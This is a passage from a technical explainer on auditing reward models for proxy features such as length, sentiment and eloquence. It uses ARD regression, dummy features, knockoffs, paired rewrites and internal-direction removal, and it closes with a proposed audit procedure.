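The most thorough check is to sample the weights and precisions of a smaller model with the same named features. This can require hundreds or thousands of draws, and for a Gaussian process each draw takes at least as much computation as one step of an ordinary fit. Cai reports that Eriksson and Jankowiak, who developed a sparse prior for Gaussian processes with many inputs, found sampling essential for recovering the relevant inputs. Sampling also shows when the data are not enough to tell which of two features matters. For example,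 length may have a high relevance score and thoroughness almost none in some draws, and the reverse in others. A search for the single best fit would find only one of these patterns.

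## Auditing a finished reward model with labelled features and edited responses

Most reward models in use are neural networks that somebody else has already trained without ARD. An auditor can still run any text through such a model and read the score. In one kind of audit, the auditor labels the features of many responses and relates the labels to the scores. In another, the auditor edits a response and checks whether its score changes. ARD is a method for the first kind, and the second tests whether the features ARD finds affect the score.

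### Wanted features and spoilers

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) audited two public reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Both are versions of DeBERTa, a language model with 435 million parameters. OpenAssistant trained one on three datasets about the quality of answers and summaries, and the other on the same three plus HH-RLHF, whose 160,800 pairs concern helpfulness and harmlessness. Comparing the two shows what adding HH-RLHF changed.

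GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text in HH-RLHF for the presence or absence of 19 features. Training was supposed to instil the two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness. Revel and colleagues call the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, spoiler features, because a reward model might pick them up by accident. Not all of the spoiler features are proxies, since they include breaking someone's privacy, which most developers would want a reward model to penalise.

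They then regressed the scores on the labels:

$$r(t_i) = a_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if a text in pair $i$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $a_i$ is a constant that absorbs the effect of the prompt. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, called the feature imprint, is the estimated difference in score between texts with and without the feature when all other labels are the same.

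| | Without HH-RLHF | With HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Imprint of harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Imprint of eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Pairs ranked as the annotators ranked them | 57% | 74% |

On the Bradley-Terry scale, an imprint of 2.09 gives a harmless answer an 89% chance of beating a harmful one with otherwise identical labels. Eloquence became less influential but still added 0.81 points.

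The model trained on HH-RLHF still ranked 26% of the pairs differently from the annotators, including 8% where the other model had agreed with them. Some of these disagreements probably come from poor data. Where both models disagreed with the annotators, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the annotators' choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both models agreed with them. These rates cover only the 27% of pairs in which the labels favoured one text, so for most of the dataset the labels can't show which ranking was right.

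To test the spoilers, Revel and colleagues had another language model, Mistral 7B, reword a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. They then repeated the labelling and scoring. Agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%, and sentiment was the only feature with a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new misranking reportedly rose by a factor of 1.13 when the chosen text became less positive, and by 1.12 when the rejected text became more positive.

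These factors are hard to reconcile with the sample size. A factor of 1.13 corresponds to a logistic coefficient of 0.12. With about 1,600 pairs, the standard error of such a coefficient is at least 0.1, so 0.12 could not have been significant. If the 0.12 came from an ordinary linear regression instead, it would mean that a change in sentiment raised the probability of a misranking by 12 percentage points, which would be a large effect.

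The labels are also a weak point. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them, and they warn of circularity when language models assess one another.

### An ARD prior on the imprints

Both texts in a pair share the constant $a_i$, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

$$r(t_i^{\text{chosen}}) - r(t_i^{\text{rejected}}) = \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, d_{i\tau} + \text{error}$$

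The difference in labels, $d_{i\tau}$, is −1, 0 or 1. The regression is the linear model of margins from the earlier explanation of ARD, with differences in the reward model's score instead of the raters' margins. Giving each $\beta_\tau$ its own precision turns it into ARD, and with 19 features the fit takes a fraction of a second.

ARD would be more lenient than the published analysis, which uses a Bonferroni correction for testing many features. With 19 tests, an estimate must be about three standard errors from zero to pass the corrected test, but only one to be kept by ARD. If none of the 17 spoilers affected the scores, ARD would still keep about five of them, while the corrected test would usually flag none.

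Revel and colleagues also removed any feature that the others predicted too well, setting a limit of 5 on the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$. Two features with a correlation of 0.9, like thoroughness and length in the earlier example, have a factor of 5.3. Removing length before the regression would shift most of its effect to thoroughness. ARD could start with both features, though it might still prune the wrong one.

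### A target that costs almost nothing to query

Unlike raters, who are inconsistent, a reward model normally returns the same score whenever it receives the same text, so the noise in this regression is the part of the score that the labels don't explain. Scoring more responses shrinks the standard errors but not the unexplained part, and an auditor can score as many responses as the available compute allows.

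Suppose that the noise level is 1 and that a standardised feature has a true weight of 0.01:

| Queries | Standard error | Chance that ARD keeps the feature | Chance that ARD keeps a feature with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05 | 33% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 52% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | nearly 100% | 32% |

With 400 queries, ARD prunes the feature about two times in three, almost as often as it prunes a useless one. It almost certainly keeps the feature with a million queries, although the reward model is the same. A large network's score probably depends at least slightly on nearly every property of a text, so ARD will keep nearly every feature if the audit is big enough.

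The auditor should therefore report the size of the effect. In the example, a million queries give a weight of about 0.010, with a 95% interval of ±0.002. Increasing the feature by one standard deviation raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 50.25%, which is negligible unless a chatbot can increase the feature by much more. An increase of 20 standard deviations would raise the chance to 55% if the effect stayed linear.

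The interval is too narrow if the million responses answer only a few thousand prompts, because responses to the same prompt share unlabelled properties. The weight also depends on which responses the auditor chose, since a straight line fitted to short answers can have a different slope from one fitted to long answers.

Fitting ARD to the reward model's scores and to the human choices for the same pairs can reveal features that the model weights more heavily than people did, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found for jargon.

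Even a million natural responses can fail to determine the effect of an edit. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that if an edit moves a network's internal state in a direction in which the observed inputs never vary, the observed inputs and outputs are compatible with any effect. The proof adds a term to the network's response. This term is zero for every observed input but has an arbitrary slope in the unexplored direction, so no statistic computed from those inputs and outputs, including a relevance score, can detect it. The earlier example in which thoroughness and length always coincide is a simple case.

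### Dummy features

In 2006, Linkletter and colleagues proposed using dummy features to set a cutoff for selecting features in Gaussian processes. According to *Bayesian Variable Selection via Hierarchical Gaussian Process Model in Computer Experiments* (2024), their method adds an inert input and uses it to create a reference distribution for judging the real inputs. In an audit, the analyst could refit the Gaussian process many times, each time with a new dummy, and keep only features that score higher than 95% of the dummies.

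In linear ARD with a standard error of 0.05, 95% of dummy features get a prior variance below 0.0071. Length had a prior variance of 0.0375 in the original example, well above that cutoff. Shuffling a real feature's column among the pairs makes a better dummy than drawing random numbers, because it preserves how rare the feature is. With 84 features, a 95% cutoff still admits about four irrelevant ones, so a cautious auditor could add 84 dummies and use the highest prior variance among them as the cutoff.

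Dummy features don't stop negligible features from passing when the sample is huge. With a million queries, the 95% cutoff falls to about 0.000003, so a feature with a negligible weight of 0.01 easily passes with a score of about 0.0001.

A useful further check is to shuffle the reward scores among the responses and confirm that the method then finds no relevant features. Simon Fraser University's *Linkletter et al. (2006) No Signal Function* describes a similar test with ten inputs and an output that is pure noise. The page cites a warning from Welch that a model in which no input matters is hard to distinguish from one in which every input does. A Gaussian process can imitate noise by giving every input a short lengthscale, which would make them all look relevant.

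### Knockoffs

A shuffled column lacks the correlations with other features that a proxy has. Knockoffs are synthetic variables that keep these correlations. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced a version in which swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.

The analyst fits one model to the real features and the knockoffs together and calculates

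$$W_j = |Z_j| - |\tilde Z_j|$$

where $Z_j$ is the importance of feature $j$ and $\tilde Z_j$ that of its knockoff. For an irrelevant feature, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. For a cutoff $t$, let $N_+$ be the number of features whose $W_j$ is at least $t$, and $N_-$ the number whose $W_j$ is $-t$ or lower. For a target rate $q$ of false discoveries, the analyst finds the smallest $t$ for which

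$$\frac{1 + N_-}{N_+} \le q$$

and keeps the $N_+$ features that reach it. If 20 features are above $t$ and one is below $-t$, the ratio is $2/20 = 10\%$.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 10% requires the method to select at least ten features or none. It would therefore return an empty list for a reward model with five strong proxies and no other relevant features. Raising the target to 20% would allow a list of five.

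Suppose length has a correlation of 0.6 with thoroughness and no effect of its own on the reward. If thoroughness is on the list of features, length has no systematic advantage over its knockoff, which has the same correlation with thoroughness. If thoroughness is missing, length tends to score higher than its knockoff because it contains information about the missing cause. Knockoffs therefore help with correlated features only when the list includes the features that affect the reward.

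Knockoffs also lose power when features are strongly correlated. In a standard construction for normally distributed features, if two features have a correlation of 0.9, each has a correlation of 0.8 with its own knockoff. The feature and its knockoff are then hard to distinguish, so a real effect may produce only a small $W_j$.

In 2020, *An Automatic Relevance Determination Prior Bayesian Neural Network for Controlled Variable Selection* combined knockoffs with an ARD network, using the network's squared first-layer weights to measure feature importance. In a simulation with 100 correlated features, ten of them relevant, the ARD network found more of the relevant features than an ordinary network or a random forest. All three methods kept the average false discovery rate below the target over 100 repetitions.

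The study also chose among eleven features for predicting the output of a Norwegian wind farm, then trained an ordinary network on those it chose. The table gives the average prediction error over 30 runs.

| Target rate of false discoveries | Selected with an ordinary network | Selected with the ARD network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,258 | 7,326 |
| 25% | 6,745 | 6,124 |
| 30% | 7,428 | 5,173 |
| 40% | 4,398 | 3,718 |
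| 50% | 3,230 | 2,992 |

ARD did better at every target except the strictest. But the errors were more than twice as large at 20% as at 50%, so the stricter target evidently removed useful inputs. With eleven candidates and a target of 20%, the method must select either none or at least five, which may explain some of the increase in error.

Comparing each feature with its own knockoff should also reduce ARD's bias against linear effects, since the feature and its knockoff would both have small weights if the effect is linear. It probably doesn't remove the bias, because all features share one cutoff $t$ and a linear effect would still tend to have a small $W_j$.

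Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to test which sparse autoencoder features of a language model with 70 million parameters help predict whether a film-review sentence is positive. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, too many to estimate their correlations from 4,096 sentences, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of them.

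Enkhbayar concludes that at most 10% of the 129 selected units are false selections, but the guarantee applies to the average over many runs, and this was a single run. The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of the features is known. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, although a unit that is zero for most texts is far from normally distributed. The selected units help predict the sentiment labels, but this does not show that the language model itself uses them.

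### Editing one attribute of a response

Editing a response directly tests whether a reward model relies on an attribute, but an edit rarely changes only that attribute. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then having GPT-4o rewrite each review to switch its first letter from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. The first letter should have almost no effect on the reward. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when it no longer began with a vowel. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that the reward model lowers the score of reviews that begin with a vowel.

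To correct this, Reber and colleagues rewrite the text a second time, back to its original attribute, and compare the two rewrites. In the example, the second rewrite also scored −5.6, giving an effect of zero. Across the reviews, this estimate stayed near zero as they added more typos, while the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The correction works if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's. If the rewriter corrects typos in both directions, the first condition is met. It may not be met when the rewrite changes length, because a language model can add examples when it lengthens an answer and remove caveats when it shortens one. Two rewrites would then still differ in content.

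Even a very short edit can change two attributes. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models penalise hedging by beginning an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the hedge was added to the correct answer. The hedge also made the answer seven words longer, although the extra length is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

Editing can also test explanations that nobody listed beforehand. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show a language model two responses and have it propose behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. For each proposal, they add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. They then train the language model to prefer proposals that pass.

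| Reward model | GPT-4o's proposals that passed | Best trained explainer |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 1.7B | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 45.3% |

Most of the plausible explanations therefore failed, even after training. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% of explanations would pass, so some probably passed by chance. Repeating each edit on many response pairs would help separate chance passes from real effects.

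### Intervening inside the reward model

An auditor with access to the network can change its internal state and leave the text alone. Fein and colleagues collected verbose and concise versions of correct answers, averaged the network's final representation $h$ over each group, and took the difference between the averages as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the representation of every response:

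$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

If the reward is $w^\top h + b$, removing the direction $p$ changes the reward by $-(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$, which is zero if the final layer gives $p$ no weight.

In the older DeBERTa reward model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 on a general benchmark. Across the five models Fein and colleagues tested, average accuracy on that benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

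When Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreement with the user, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones. The direction evidently carries useful information as well as the bias. The length direction may not represent length alone either, because the verbose answers, which averaged 477 words compared with 171 for the shorter ones, also differed in how much they explained.

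In BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues similarly edit the final weights $w$ along directions for named attributes. For each new dataset, they choose which attributes to correct using only the responses and their scores.

Sparse autoencoders provide many more candidate features than a list of named directions. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trained them on four reward models and studied pairs that the models ranked correctly until a rewording with the same meaning reversed the ranking. For one strong model, a small classifier using the autoencoder's units distinguished reworded pairs from originals 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% using the raw representation. Part of this gap may come from averaging the raw representation over all words, which can cancel brief signals that the units preserve.

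The researchers then tried two repairs. One suppressed the units that rewording activated most, and the other left the network unchanged and added a learned correction to its score. The table gives accuracy on a harmlessness dataset and on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark.

| Reward model and repair | Reworded pairs | Original pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B, none | 0% | 100% | 87.0% |
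| Skywork Llama 8B, units suppressed | 29.5% | 85.8% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Llama 8B, learned correction | 20.5% | 93.8% | 87.1% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B, none | 0% | 100% | 83.0% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B, units suppressed | 44.0% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B, learned correction | 33.3% | 93.5% | 83.0% |

The first two columns start at 0% and 100% because of how the researchers chose the pairs. Suppressing the units fixed more rankings than the learned correction but damaged others. The units may also carry useful information, or the damage may come from the autoencoder, since the method replaces the network's representation with an imperfect reconstruction. Running the reconstruction without suppressing any units would show how much damage it causes on its own.

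Finding a unit that predicts an output is much easier than finding one that controls it. Guo and colleagues studied language models, not reward models, and set single units to zero to see how the probability of an answer changed. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", zeroing the unit that an association measure ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the unit ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, predictions based on the network's gradients got the direction of the change right in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for predictions from a linear regression.

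The regression did worse than a coin toss, perhaps because it often predicts no change. It uses only the last word of the prompt, where many units are inactive. Guo and colleagues also compared at most eleven prompts at a time, far fewer than an audit of a reward model would use. The gradients are still the better guide, and an auditor who has the reward model's weights can calculate them with little compute.

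A unit also needs a description before it can count as a proxy, and the usual method is to read the texts that activate it. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that for 70.7% of the units with reliable descriptions, the meaning inferred from those texts differed from the meaning inferred from how changing the unit affected the output. A unit that responds to polite text may therefore do something other than reward politeness.

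### From candidates to tests

The following sequence of steps combines these studies with the earlier results on ARD. No published audit seems to have carried out all of them.

1. List the features and label them in many responses, with several responses to each prompt. Have a second labeller repeat a sample, and discard features on which the two often disagree.
2. Run the responses through the reward model and fit linear ARD to the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Add a sensitivity measure from a Gaussian process to catch curved effects.
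3. Calibrate the results with shuffled columns, or with knockoffs if the list is long enough. Report every effect in reward points, with an interval.
4. Choose features to edit. Take those with the largest effects, those that a chatbot could push furthest, and any whose misuse would be serious, such as refusals, even if ARD pruned them. Add a random sample of the other pruned features. If edits to 20 of these leave the score unchanged, the share of pruned features that the model relies on is probably below 14%.
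5. Edit each feature in both directions, using two rewrites. Label the edited responses for every feature on the list, so that unintended changes become visible, and regress the change in score on all the changes in labels.
6. If the network's weights are available, remove the corresponding internal direction and check that the effect of the edit shrinks. If it doesn't, the direction or its description is probably wrong.
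7. Use the reward model to select the best of many answers to each prompt, and measure whether the feature becomes more common as the number of answers grows.

The auditor should use the edits in step 5 to decide whether the model relies on a feature. If ARD ranked a feature highly but it fails this test, it probably stood in for another feature missing from the list. The responses that contain the first feature are a good place to look for the missing one.
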